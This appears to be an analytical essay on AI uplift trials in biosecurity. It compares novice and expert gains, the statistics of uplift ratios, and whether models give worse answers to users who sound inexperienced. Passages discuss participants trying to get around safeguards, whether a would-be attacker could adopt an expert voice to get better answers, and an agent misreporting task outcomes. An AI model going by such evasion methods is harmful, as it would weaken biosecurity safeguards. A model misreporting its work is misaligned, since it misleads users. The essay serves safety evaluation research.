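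The models in this trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. They asked participants about their education and fluency in English and have published the trial's data, so other researchers could give current models the original messages alongside versions rewritten to sound more expert.

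### A closer test of wording

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a medical study of newer models, comes closer to isolating the effect of voice. It started with 60 published case descriptions written in the first person but with a doctor's precision. A language model rewrote each one as an ordinary patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked every rewrite, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

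Six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then judged how soon each patient needed care. When they answered in their own words, they were right 80.6% of the time with the original wording and 78.7% with the patients' wording. Four of the models did worse with the patients' wording and two did better. When the models had to choose a letter, they were right 81.8% of the time with the original wording and 84.4% with the patients' wording, although the original prompt also had extra restrictions, such as a ban on clarifying questions.

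These results don't suggest that models answer much or consistently worse when the user sounds like a layperson. But both versions came from a patient, so the study did not compare a novice with a specialist. It also covered single messages about ordinary medicine, where questions from the public are to be expected.

The effect of answer format was sometimes far larger. In an earlier experiment by the same team, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma case in all 25 attempts when it answered freely, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 25 to zero. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A model's standalone score therefore depends partly on the test, and a trial that compares models with people needs to give both the same answer format.

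### What the gap can and cannot show

Let S be the standalone score and T the score of novices with models. The gap between them can be written as

S − T = M + Q + V + U − H

M is the effect of mismatched conditions, such as a different model or answer format, and can be positive or negative. Q is the loss from weaker questions, including ones that leave out facts. V is the loss from answer degradation, and U is the loss when people misuse or ignore good answers. H is what people add by searching the web, comparing models or catching mistakes. The order in which researchers correct for Q, V and U changes the size of each but not their sum.

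A trial that reports only S and T gives one equation with five unknowns. In the molecular biology test, the gap of about 24 points could have arisen without any degradation if novices chose weaker models and rejected good advice. On the pathogen questions, novices scored almost the same as the average model. But if their own research added 10 points, something else must have lowered their scores by about 10, and degradation could be part of it.

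The gap doesn't set an upper limit on degradation, because people's own contributions can offset some or all of the loss. A wider gap in a later trial also doesn't mean that models have started answering novices worse, because a new model might raise S while people keep ignoring the same share of its advice.

When the model alone outscores assisted novices, its standalone score is a poor estimate of what those participants achieved. The conversation logs are the best place to start looking for the cause. If a novice pasted in the full question, received the right answer and submitted something else, a worse answer from the model did not cause the error. If the novice asked in their own words and got a wrong answer, the cause could be the novice's voice or facts missing from the message, and only a controlled rewrite of the message can separate the two.

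## Why novice and expert uplift figures are hard to compare

If models give novices worse answers, we would expect novices to gain less from a model than experts do. Comparing trial results for the two groups is not an easy way to check this, because experts gained more in some trials and novices in others. The groups also differ in much besides expertise, and a single pair of results can support either conclusion, depending on whether a reader measures the gain as a ratio or a difference.

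### Trials that point in opposite directions

Evidence that experts gain more comes mainly from OpenAI's January 2024 study, in which experts gained 0.88 points out of 10 in accuracy and students gained 0.25. In completeness, a measure of how much necessary detail an answer contained, experts gained 0.82 and students gained 0.41.

However, only the experts had the research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. A simple text search by OpenAI found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A second count, which used GPT-4 as the judge, found a smaller gap, with problems in 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. Students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. Even when neither version refused, the two behaved differently. In one example, the research version listed 18 items and the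 standard version listed 10. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore have come from the model they used.

The difference between the two gains is also weak statistical evidence. Experts gained 0.88 points and students gained 0.25, a difference of 0.63. If both gains have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times as large, so the difference is only about half as many standard errors from zero as the experts' gain. Even the experts' gain was not significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. OpenAI also declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, because its students were more educated and experienced than planned, with a median age of 25.

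RAND published a red-team study in the same year, in which teams wrote plans for a biological attack. Teams with a language model did not do significantly better than teams without one. Teams using one of the two models tested scored slightly lower than teams without a model, and teams using the other scored slightly higher. The participants used public versions of the models, and refusals hindered them. OpenAI suggests that its own study may have found more uplift because it used an unrestricted model, a larger sample and a different rubric, and because its participants worked individually and for a much shorter time. RAND's result is little help in judging who gains most, because RAND scored each team's plan rather than each person.

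Anthropic's trials suggest that novices gain more than experts. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic describes a trial in which novices, 8 to 10 in each group, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio Anthropic gives as 2.53. In a separate trial, people with doctorates had to write a demanding virology protocol, and Opus 4 raised their scores by a factor of 1.82. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 shows the same pattern, with ratios of 1.53 for novices and 1.32 for experts.

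Anthropic ran the virology trial again for Claude Opus 4.5, and in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. The scores below are percentages of the available marks:

| Model and task | Participants | Internet alone | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, acquisition plan | Novices | 25 | 63 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4, virology protocol | PhD-level | 27.4 | 49.8 | 22.4 | 1.8 |
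| Opus 4.5, virology protocol | PhD-level | 33.9 | 66.8 | 32.9 | 2.0 |
| Mythos Preview, virology protocol | PhD-level | 37 | 64 | 27 | 1.7 |

The control scores for the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 virology trials are calculated from the published ratios. The mean scores for Mythos Preview are read from a chart. Some readers give 37% for the control group, but the chart has two control groups, and another reading gives 27% for one of them.

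With Opus 4, novices gained more than experts on both measures, the opposite of OpenAI's result. But the novices planned a whole project, while the experts worked on one difficult part. The groups were also very small. Anthropic gives each of the two novice scores a margin of 13 points, and at the extremes of those margins the ratio between the scores could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Every participant in the novice trial also made at least one critical error, so a score of 63% did not mean a workable plan.

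The system card for Mythos Preview contains support for both views. Several specialists who tested the model told Anthropic that it helps most where the user knows least. One warned that this impression may arise because people struggle to recognize errors outside their own field. In another exercise, ten biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios. Graders judged none of their plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The specialists consistently produced largely feasible plans, and Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies abilities people already have. But Anthropic also assumes that such specialists can find credible routes without a model, so their better plans show higher performance but not necessarily more uplift.

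### The same help on different scales

In Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. Set beside the 37% and 64% of the PhD-level biologists in the Mythos Preview trial, the result depends on the measure:

| Measure | Novices, 5% to 17% | PhD-level biologists, 37% to 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 12 points | 27 points |
| Ratio | 3.4 | 1.7 |
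| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Share of the missing marks gained | 13% | 43% |

The novices are ahead on two of these measures and the experts on the other two. The trials used different tasks, models and scoring, so the table compares only the scales and does not show which group a model helps more. Using 27% for the biologists' control score would raise their difference to 37 points and their ratio to 2.4, but the difference and the ratio would still put different groups ahead.

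Such conflicts are almost unavoidable when one group starts much higher. The biologists would have had to score 126% to match the novices' ratio of 3.4. Any gain from just over 12 points to the maximum of 63 would have given them the larger difference and the smaller ratio.

The same limit affects safety thresholds. Before the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic judged that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Because the control group scored 25%, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of 4. Anthropic also named an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference in scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

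An uplift ratio can also change because the control group's score changes. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control score rose from about 27% to 34%. The ratio was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as an important signal. Measured against the earlier control group, the same score would have given a ratio of 2.4, though that comparison would be unfair because the participants with Opus 4.5 also had more time. Still, the amount of time a developer gives people to search the internet can affect whether the ratio falls above or below a threshold.

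A model can multiply novices' and experts' odds of success by the same factor and still produce different gains in percentage points. If it triples everyone's odds, a novice who starts with a 5% chance of success rises to 13.6%, a gain of about 9 points, while an expert who starts at 37% rises to 63.8%, a gain of about 27 points. A reader who looks only at points would conclude that the model helps experts three times as much.

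Scoring rules can widen the gap further. In OpenAI's study, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no marks for more advanced steps in that section. If a model gives a novice and an expert the same help with the later steps, only someone who got the preliminary step right gains marks from it. This may have reduced the students' measured gains, though they still caught up with unaided experts on two of the five tasks.

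Neither the difference nor the ratio can show whether a model gives novices worse answers. Novices can gain more points than experts despite receiving worse answers, because they had more to learn. They can also gain fewer points from identical answers because they cannot use them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word conflates distinct research questions. That objection applies especially when one number describes both groups.

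### What else differs between the groups

Researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without a model, but they cannot randomly assign them to be novices or experts. The uplift measured within each group may be sound, but the gap between the groups could partly reflect other traits that tend to accompany expertise.

Differences in safeguards are the easiest to remove, because researchers can give everyone the same version of a model. Outside a study, access may still depend on who the user is. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas, including biology. A trial that gave experts Mythos 5 and novices Fable 5 would repeat the problem in OpenAI's study.

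Supervision also differed in OpenAI's study. The experts worked at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones and a supervisor watched their screens. The students had live supervision but not these extra controls, so those in the control arm probably had more opportunity to consult a chatbot secretly. Any who did would have reduced the students' measured uplift.

Experts are not necessarily better than novices at prompting models. About half of the students in OpenAI's study used language models every day, compared with very few of the experts, and the students tended to send more messages. But in the ten responses OpenAI read from each group, the experts asked more detailed questions, as expected given their greater knowledge of biology. The students may have been better at using a chatbot but less able to tell it which details mattered. OpenAI found no effect of prior experience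 with models on accuracy, although its samples were too small to rule one out.

Motivation could favour either group. Specialists may persist with a difficult protocol out of professional pride, or stop once they have worked their paid hours. Novices may be excited by the work or give up early. Unless a study measures effort, readers can mistake the effects of persistence for those of expertise.

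Studies also differ in whom they call a novice or an expert. Anthropic calls the participants in its Opus 4 trial novices but doesn't define the term for that trial. For a separate set of questions in the same system card, a novice was someone with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Half of Hong and colleagues' novices came from the biological sciences, so many of them could have joined OpenAI's study as students. Anthropic called the PhD-level participants in its Opus 4.5 trial experts, but stressed that those in its Mythos Preview trial had no expertise in weapons or defence. A biologist who is reasonably called an expert when compared with undergraduates could also reasonably be called a generalist when compared with virologists.

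### One model, two treatments

Writing skill is a different kind of problem because it can change what the model supplies. It is as if the pharmacist in a drug trial gave every patient the same drug but set the dose based on their handwriting, with neat writers getting more. If neat writers recovered faster, the researchers could not tell whether they responded better to the drug or just received more of it.

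"Access to the same model" can hide a similar difference. If a model gives better answers to people who write like specialists, the two groups receive different treatments even when they use the same version with the same settings. The two uplifts are

novice uplift = T(novices, answers given to novices) − C(novices)

expert uplift = T(experts, answers given to experts) − C(experts)

where T is the average score with the model and C is the average score without it. Both the people and the answers change between the two lines. To learn how much more experts get out of the same help, researchers would need a score that neither trial contains, such as T(novices, answers given to experts).

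Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices score 20 without a model and 38 with it, while experts score 40 and 70. Their uplifts are 18 and 30 points, a gap of 12. If novices would have scored 43 had the model answered them as it answers people who sound like experts, worse answers account for 5 points of the gap. If they would still have scored 38, worse answers account for none of the gap. The published trial would report the same scores in both cases, so readers couldn't use those scores to tell which was true.

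Writing skill can also affect the control arm, because a person who knows the right terms will probably find better web pages. Comparing uplift removes only the part of this advantage that is equal in both arms.

### The trouble with adjusting for writing skill

A common response to a difference between groups is to adjust for it. Researchers could score how each participant writes, compare novices and experts who write similarly, and average the results. In this invented example, the gains are in points:

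| Group | Write like beginners | Write like specialists | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 novices | 80 people, gain of 15 | 20 people, gain of 21 | 16.2 |
| 100 experts | 20 people, gain of 23 | 80 people, gain of 29 | 27.8 |

Experts gain 11.6 points more than novices on average. Among experts and novices who write alike, the gap is 8 points, so adjusting for writing removes 3.6 points.

Whether to remove the points that come from writing style depends on why the experts write as they do. Years of training teach people the vocabulary of their field and the order in which a specialist presents a problem. If training makes 60 more people in every hundred write like specialists, and writing that way adds 6 points, then 3.6 points (60% of 6) are part of the effect of expertise. Removing them understates how much more a novice would gain after becoming an expert. Statisticians call this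 over-adjustment, because it blocks one of the routes by which the cause produces its effect.

The 3.6 points could also come from recruitment. If most of the experts happened to be native English speakers and most of the novices were not, the difference in writing would have little to do with biology, and adjusting for it would make the comparison fairer. But writing skill includes both general fluency, which comes largely from schooling and first language, and technical phrasing, which comes largely from training in the field. A single score for "writing quality" cannot separate them. All of OpenAI's participants were US citizens or permanent residents, which probably reduced the variation in fluency but not in technical phrasing.

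Adjusting for voice can also remove some of the effect of knowledge. A novice who writes like a specialist may have read widely about the subject and might gain more from a model as a result. The 6-point advantage in the table would then come partly from knowledge and partly from voice. If few experts write like beginners, the adjusted figure will also depend on a handful of unusual people.

Rewriting the messages, as in the replay described earlier, avoids most of these problems because it changes how they sound while keeping the person and the facts the same. Another approach is to give every participant a partner who is skilled at using language models. Anthropic reports an exercise of this kind for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, in which five biologists with doctorates were each paired with such an expert. The teams had 16 hours to develop a way to protect a crop from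 an engineered disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that skilled use of a model can make up for much of a gap in subject knowledge, at least among people who already have doctorates in biology. But the exercise had only five teams and no group working without the model, so it cannot provide an uplift figure for either generalists or specialists.

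The same system card also has evidence that subject knowledge still matters. Anthropic's STEM fellows found during testing that they needed their own expertise to frame questions that produced useful information. Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A skilled partner can improve the wording of a question but may not know when to challenge an answer.

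### What practitioners advise

People who had run uplift studies knew about some of these problems. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed several of them for STREAM, an August 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and included their advice as preliminary guidance.

Several interviewees said that results in the arm with a model depend heavily on how well participants use AI tools. Most thought that a study meant to find a model's maximum capability should train its participants or recruit people already familiar with such tools. But if only the arm with the model gets training, the lessons may also teach those participants some biology. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both arms to avoid this.

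Many of the practitioners had seen participants use the models less than the researchers expected. Some had seen people rely on a model and forget they could also search the internet. Either habit could be more common among novices or among experts, which would change the gap between them. Giving people several models may raise their scores, because they can ask one to check another, but that does not suit a developer that wants to know about a single model.

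The guidance notes that researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to decide which of terrorists' characteristics matter when choosing participants. Several practitioners recommended recording participants' education, background in chemistry and biology, experience with AI, and cognitive or behavioural traits. Company employees may be more technically skilled than most attackers, and people with security clearances may know more about the subject. The guidance also recommends pay and bonuses to bring participants' persistence closer to that of a determined attacker, although bonuses give the control arm a reason to cheat.

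McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to disclose:

- how they defined the people they wanted, including what "novice" meant in practice
- how they recruited participants, and their age, education and relevant experience
- what AI training participants received and what experience they already had
- which models they used, with which safeguards and additional tools
- what effects the study was large enough to detect
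- how the researchers prevented and recorded breaches of the rules

OpenAI's 2024 report provides most of this, so outsiders can see how unequal its two groups were. Anthropic's account of the Opus 4 trial names the firms that supplied participants and states that the safeguards were off, but it does not define "novice" and gives only a range for the size of each group. Readers cannot tell whether the trial's novices resembled OpenAI's students.

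The guidance does not include measures of how participants write. It would be useful to add their fluency in the language of the study and blind ratings of how expert their messages sound. Researchers should publish the gap between novices and experts both with and without adjustment for these measures, since the two figures measure different things.

### Expert uplift as an early warning

Some biosecurity specialists argue that researchers should worry less about comparing novices with experts and concentrate on experts, because people who know what to ask and can judge the reply will exploit a new capability first. By the time a trial shows novices completing dangerous work, people with partial expertise may have been using the same capability for years. Past attackers have also included trained scientists. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum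 Shinrikyo, and the FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack if they could. In a country of 340 million people, 200,000 of whom have doctorates in biology, that makes about 340 potential attackers without a doctorate and 0.2 with one. For experts to account for as many extra successes as novices, a model would have to raise an expert's chance of success by about 1,700 times as many percentage points as a novice's. Equal intent is a crude assumption, and a group can recruit the expertise it lacks, but the difference in numbers is so large that it would remain even if the estimate were considerably off.

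These arguments are compatible because expert trials can warn when danger appears, while novice trials can help estimate its eventual scale. But the warning has to be based on the level experts reach with a model, not on their uplift alone, because a specialist who could already do the work has no uplift to measure. The most informative participants are probably people with some training who are stuck on particular steps.

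Anthropic already applies safeguards for its threshold on people with basic training, so its recent human tests mostly address a higher threshold, which concerns expert-backed teams and weapons worse than any in the past. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's case that the model falls short of this higher threshold depends mostly on the model's weak strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance in tests with people. Such tests may show whether a model can help specialists do something new, but they don't measure how far novices are behind specialists on known tasks.

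Answer degradation would make novices appear further behind experts. Suppose a task becomes worrying at 60 marks, experts have just reached 60 with a new model, and novices score 36. If novices gain two marks a month as models improve, they will reach 60 in 12 months. But if worse answers lowered novices' scores by 6 marks, a novice who received the same answers as an expert would already score 42 and would reach 60 in 9 months. A developer that used the trial to plan its safeguards would overestimate by three months how long it had before such a novice reached 60.

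The lag could also shrink suddenly. If a new release answered everyone equally well but was otherwise no more capable, novices in this example would gain 6 marks while the experts' scores stayed the same. A trial with experts would not reveal that change, so a developer would have to test how the new model answers messages written by novices themselves.

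## Whether a bad actor can adopt an expert voice

A novice might not have to wait for a new release to get better answers. If models respond to how a message sounds, people can change how their messages sound. The argument that a person with bad intent could escape answer degradation in this way has four premises:

1. Models give worse answers to people who sound like novices.
2. Changing how one sounds is cheap.
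3. A person with bad intent would know, or would discover, that it matters.
4. Once the voice has changed, the answers are as good as an expert's.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because much of the usefulness of an expert's question comes from its content, which adopting an expert voice doesn't change. The third has the least evidence, since nobody appears to have tested whether people notice degraded answers. The second is true of some parts of an expert voice but doubtful for others.

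### Whether models respond to voice

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from biographies placed before exam questions, and from models released in 2024. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents that operate a web browser. The 74 tasks included ordering food, booking a stay and gathering information from websites. A language model played 44 invented users and put each task in the user's own words, and the agents saw only those messages. It then rated its satisfaction in character. Completion is the share of a task's requirements that the agent met:

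| Who asked | Mean completion (%) | Mean satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original task text, no invented user | 68.9 | 4.04 |
| Experts in the field | 50.4 | 3.59 |
| Practical users with a deadline | 44.5 | 3.33 |
| Young adults | 41.4 | 3.42 |
| Older adults | 40.2 | 3.10 |

Experts got the best results of the four kinds of user from every model, but the users also asked for different things. Requirements that the user never mentioned were the main cause of 22.9% of the losses for older adults, compared with 6.2% for experts. So the groups differed in the quality of their questions, as well as in age and income.

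A second experiment in *PersonaCUABench* comes closer to isolating the effect of who the user appears to be. It gave GPT-6 Astra the same opening requests again, with the user's profile attached. The model's completion rate on information tasks fell by 2.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 5.1). The largest estimated fall, 7.0 points, was for older adults, who also got shorter answers. A shorter answer can leave out something the user asked for, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused the fall. On tasks that required an action, the completion rate rose by 2.8 points, but the interval included zero.

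This supports a modest version of the first premise, that a 2026 frontier model can serve someone slightly worse because of who they seem to be. The older adults were retired people with secondary schooling, so the model may have responded to their age rather than their schooling. The team also did not attach an expert's profile and a novice's profile to the same request, which would have measured the gap that matters for uplift studies.

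### The parts of an expert voice

An expert voice includes a claimed background, correct spelling and grammar, and a specialist's vocabulary and organization. Anyone can claim a background in one sentence and correct their spelling with software, but writing about a problem as a specialist would is harder.

A user's claimed background can change how a model represents them internally. Fuentes and Mueller added an occupation to questions from 20 professions. In nearly every profession, a relevant occupation produced a higher internal measure of the user's expertise than an unrelated one. But when they varied the user's race or gender, that measure often changed while the reading level of the answers stayed much the same. A change inside a model therefore does not necessarily affect the answers the user receives.

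Claiming expertise seems to have little effect on a model's accuracy. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 short factual questions to 14 open-weight models, with and without a suggested answer from the user. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth.) In different versions of the suggestion, the user claimed to be an expert in the subject, claimed to be an expert in another subject, or denied being an expert. Accuracy varied by at most two percentage points across these versions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) similarly found that presenting the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced learner changed how often a model accepted a wrong opinion by no more than 4.4%. Seo and colleagues included a suggested answer in every prompt that mentioned expertise, so their tests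 can't show the effect of claiming expertise alone.

Claiming a good education may also gain a user little over claiming nothing. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' matched pairs, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did no better with the educated biographies than with no biography, though with a different set of biographies, Claude did better than its baseline for three of six educated users. Overall, seeming uneducated appears to worsen answers more than seeming educated improves them.

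These results are separate from research on telling the model to act as an expert. That instruction changes the model's role but not the user's apparent identity. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions with and without such a role. A general expert role raised the depth of the answers from 3.64 to 3.82 out of 5 and lowered their clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that even a short expert role reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 71.6% to 68.0%. Neither study tests the second premise, but both give reason not to judge an answer's accuracy by how expert it sounds.

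Correcting spelling probably helps more than claiming a background, since spelling and punctuation were among the features that most affected answer quality in Zhou and colleagues' study of writing tasks. But it doesn't help people who already write correctly, and most volunteers in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, so poor spelling is unlikely to explain much of their difficulty.

An expert's vocabulary and organization are harder to guess than a novice might expect. For their study of certification exams, Li and colleagues first compared 417 queries from expert users of a business platform with 781 from intermediate users. The experts wrote slightly longer sentences (an average of 11.0 words, compared with 9.7) and used more technical terms (about 0.19 per query, compared with 0.10), but their queries were easier to read by a standard formula. Someone who filled a message with long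 words would be imitating a stereotype of expert writing. Using the right term also takes knowledge. For example, a cook who calls curdled custard a broken emulsion is using a professional term for a different fault.

### Whether rewriting helps

A language model can rewrite a message for someone who lacks the vocabulary, which would make this part of an expert voice easier to adopt. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) took real conversations in which the user had been dissatisfied with an answer, had a model rewrite the message that led to it, and generated a new answer. With GPT-4o as both rewriter and chatbot, the new answer beat the original in about 80% of cases.

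That figure overstates what rewriting achieves. The original answers came from the recorded conversations, so the comparison also changed the model that answered. When Llama 3 8B both rewrote the prompts and answered them, the new answers won only 36% of the time. When GPT-4o answered Llama's rewrites, the new answers won 59% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the responses, choosing the better one overall without checking accuracy against a known answer, although human judges gave consistent results. Rewriting also required guessing what users wanted. One user had typed only "Ruleta Casino", which could not be made into a clear request without adding content.

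In *TAPR*, Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite prompts, rewarding it partly for the quality of the resulting answers. Its rewrites raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions and school arithmetic. But the training favoured any wording that worked, and the rewritten prompts contained clearer instructions, so the gain can't be attributed to an expert voice.

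Neither study changed the voice alone. The experiments by Fraile Navarro and colleagues on symptoms and by Lucchetti and colleagues on programming terms came closer, and neither found a consistent benefit from expert wording. Wording may therefore matter less than the success of rewriting tools suggests. Changing the voice can be easy, but the easy changes may achieve little, and those that help may be changes to content.

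### Whether the user would find out

A user who gets a degraded answer usually can't tell, because they can't compare it with the reply a specialist would have received. If the answer is fluent but missing a step, nothing in it shows that the model reacted to the user's apparent inexperience. Claude 3 Opus, however, sometimes declined a science question and explained that the subject seemed outside the user's experience, which would tell the user what the model had reacted to.

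The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* give a rough idea of how easily people might miss a failure. In 800 failed runs on tasks that required an action, they believed the agent had finished the job 56% of the time. Once they saw what had changed on the website, the figure fell to 27%. Some had asked the agent to stop before the last step, so they had reason to be satisfied. In 205 runs that lost points for other reasons, users thought the job was done 55% of the time when the agent misreported the outcome, and 41% when it didn't. A language model playing a user is weak evidence about people, but a booking is easier to check than a technical explanation, which a novice is poorly equipped to check.

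Persistent people may get better answers by comparing models and revising their questions. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and found that 82% had informally tested models on their own tasks. Comparing answers side by side was one of the most common methods, and 92% judged answers partly by whether they were correct. These volunteers were unusually attentive, though. Nearly all had technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI tools every day.

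Comparing models can also fail to reveal the problem. A person who pastes the same message into three chatbots may learn which is best, but because the voice is the same each time, all three answers may be worse than a specialist would get. To detect the degradation, the person would have to vary the wording while keeping the content and the model fixed. This is close to the replay experiment that researchers have yet to run on a current frontier model.

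Even then, the difference would be hard to see. Suppose that using an expert voice turns 10% of answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. Someone who tried 20 questions in both voices would, on average, get about two answers that improved and one that got worse. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they could easily attribute that to chance. They would also need to know which answers were right to notice the difference.

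Researchers have published on the effect since 2022, so an organized group could learn about it by reading the literature. Others might benefit without knowing about it, because they already write carefully or because they reword a failed question and happen to improve it. The third premise is therefore plausible for a determined group but doubtful for an individual who gives up early. No study shows how many would-be attackers are of each kind.

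### What a change of voice cannot supply

Suppose a cyclist's chain slips whenever they pedal hard. They have read a repair manual, so they ask in a mechanic's terms how to adjust the rear gears. The model explains the adjustment correctly, but the chain keeps slipping because the chain and sprockets are worn out. A beginner who wrote that the chain slips, the bike is ten years old and nobody has ever serviced it would have asked a better question, despite sounding less expert. A mechanic would have known to check for wear first, but a person can learn a mechanic's vocabulary without learning that.

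The results for expert users in the browser tasks show the same limit. Agents completed 50.4% of the requirements when experts asked, compared with 68.9% when given the original task text, which stated everything the checker would look for. Part of this gap is artificial, because in 20.2% of the cases where experts lost points, they had asked the agent to stop early. But the experts also left things out or added conditions of their own. In the earlier invented example of 100 tasks, even a perfect imitation of an expert would have recovered only 6 of the novices' 26 lost answers.

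A model could make up for missing facts by asking about them. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents could ask the user questions, but only 24% of the 609 they asked were about something the user had left out. When the team forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before it acted, completion for the invented users went from 43.4% to 42.1%. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models handle poor prompts better than models from mid-2025 did, so this obstacle may shrink, and novices would then have less need for an expert voice.

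Imitating an expert could even make an answer worse. Experts often state a diagnosis and ask about the remedy. A novice who copies that habit may state the wrong diagnosis, and models tend to go along with such mistakes. *Check My Work?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by up to 15% when a student mentioned an incorrect answer, with the largest effect in the smallest model. In tests by Seo and colleagues, accuracy fell from 57% to 28% when the prompt presented a wrong answer as a view that the user and the model shared. Confident opinions had more influence than hesitant ones, so saying "I'm not sure" may protect beginners from their own errors. The link to imitation is conjecture, since neither study compared real experts with people imitating them.

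In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found a much stronger effect of rank than the studies of users' own claims did. They gave three small models medical exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When the hint came from a fully qualified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. Rank may have mattered more here because the physician was a third party, not the user. Seo and colleagues also found that the source of an opinion mattered when it was someone other than the user. In either case, authority made the models more likely to accept an error, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know the right answer.

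A novice also has to understand the answer. In the certification exams run by Li and colleagues, the five novices scored 56.0% when the assistant adapted its answers to their level, up from 49.2%. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a novice who convinced a model they were an expert would lose that help.

The argument can hold even if the fourth premise is only partly true. If novices can recover only a few of the lost answers by changing their voice, a trial whose participants write naturally will still understate what a novice who adapts could do. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, and it implies a smaller likely error in the trial because it includes only the loss due to voice.

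### Long conversations

Most of these experiments tested a single message or a short exchange. In a long conversation, the person has to keep up the expert voice while reacting to things they did not expect. The cyclist who asked fluently about gear adjustment may have to ask what a sprocket is. A model could then lower its estimate of the user's expertise, and its later answers might get worse.

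Parts of this are well supported. Earlier messages contain evidence of expertise, since Park and colleagues could estimate a person's level fairly well from a set of previous queries. They also found that people's ratings of their own expertise rose during a session as they grew familiar with a topic and fell when they met an unfamiliar concept. But it is conjecture that a chatbot would lower its estimate of a user's expertise after one naive question, and a further conjecture that its answers would become less accurate as a result.

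A long conversation could also make an expert voice easier to maintain. If it begins at a specialist's level, the model's own technical replies may keep later answers at that level whatever the user writes. The user may also learn the right terms and some of the underlying knowledge from those replies, and so have less to imitate. Sarkar and colleagues found that most models' rewrites of users' messages worked better after five or more turns, when there was more context to show what the person wanted. That suggests a long conversation can help make up for a poorly worded question, even as it reveals the user's lack of expertise. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to follow the same people over many turns, with and without rewritten messages, and measure how the accuracy of the answers changes.

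## Whether degraded answers lower real uplift or only measured uplift

A trial of ordinary novices estimates uplift roughly correctly for would-be misusers who write as they usually do, but probably underestimates it for those who adapt to get better answers. Whether degraded answers make the world safer therefore depends on whose uplift a developer or regulator needs to know.

### Whose uplift matters

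In the earlier invented example, novices completed 40 of 100 tasks with a model and 25 without it, an uplift of 15 points. With the answers the model gives to an expert voice, the estimated uplift rose to 19.4 points. With full support, it could reach 55 points if training, good tools and a skilled partner let novices get the 80 correct answers that experts get and use all of them.

| Whose uplift | Invented figure | Decision that needs it |
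|---|---|---|
| A typical novice who does not adapt | 15 points | Estimating how many extra successes to expect among ordinary misusers |
| An adapting actor | 19.4 points | Judging whether the safeguards on a released model are enough |
| A novice with full support | Up to 55 points | Ruling out any need for safeguards, or releasing a model that nobody can recall |

A high figure for typical novices would settle all three decisions, because people who adapt or have more support should do at least as well, but a low figure would settle only the first.

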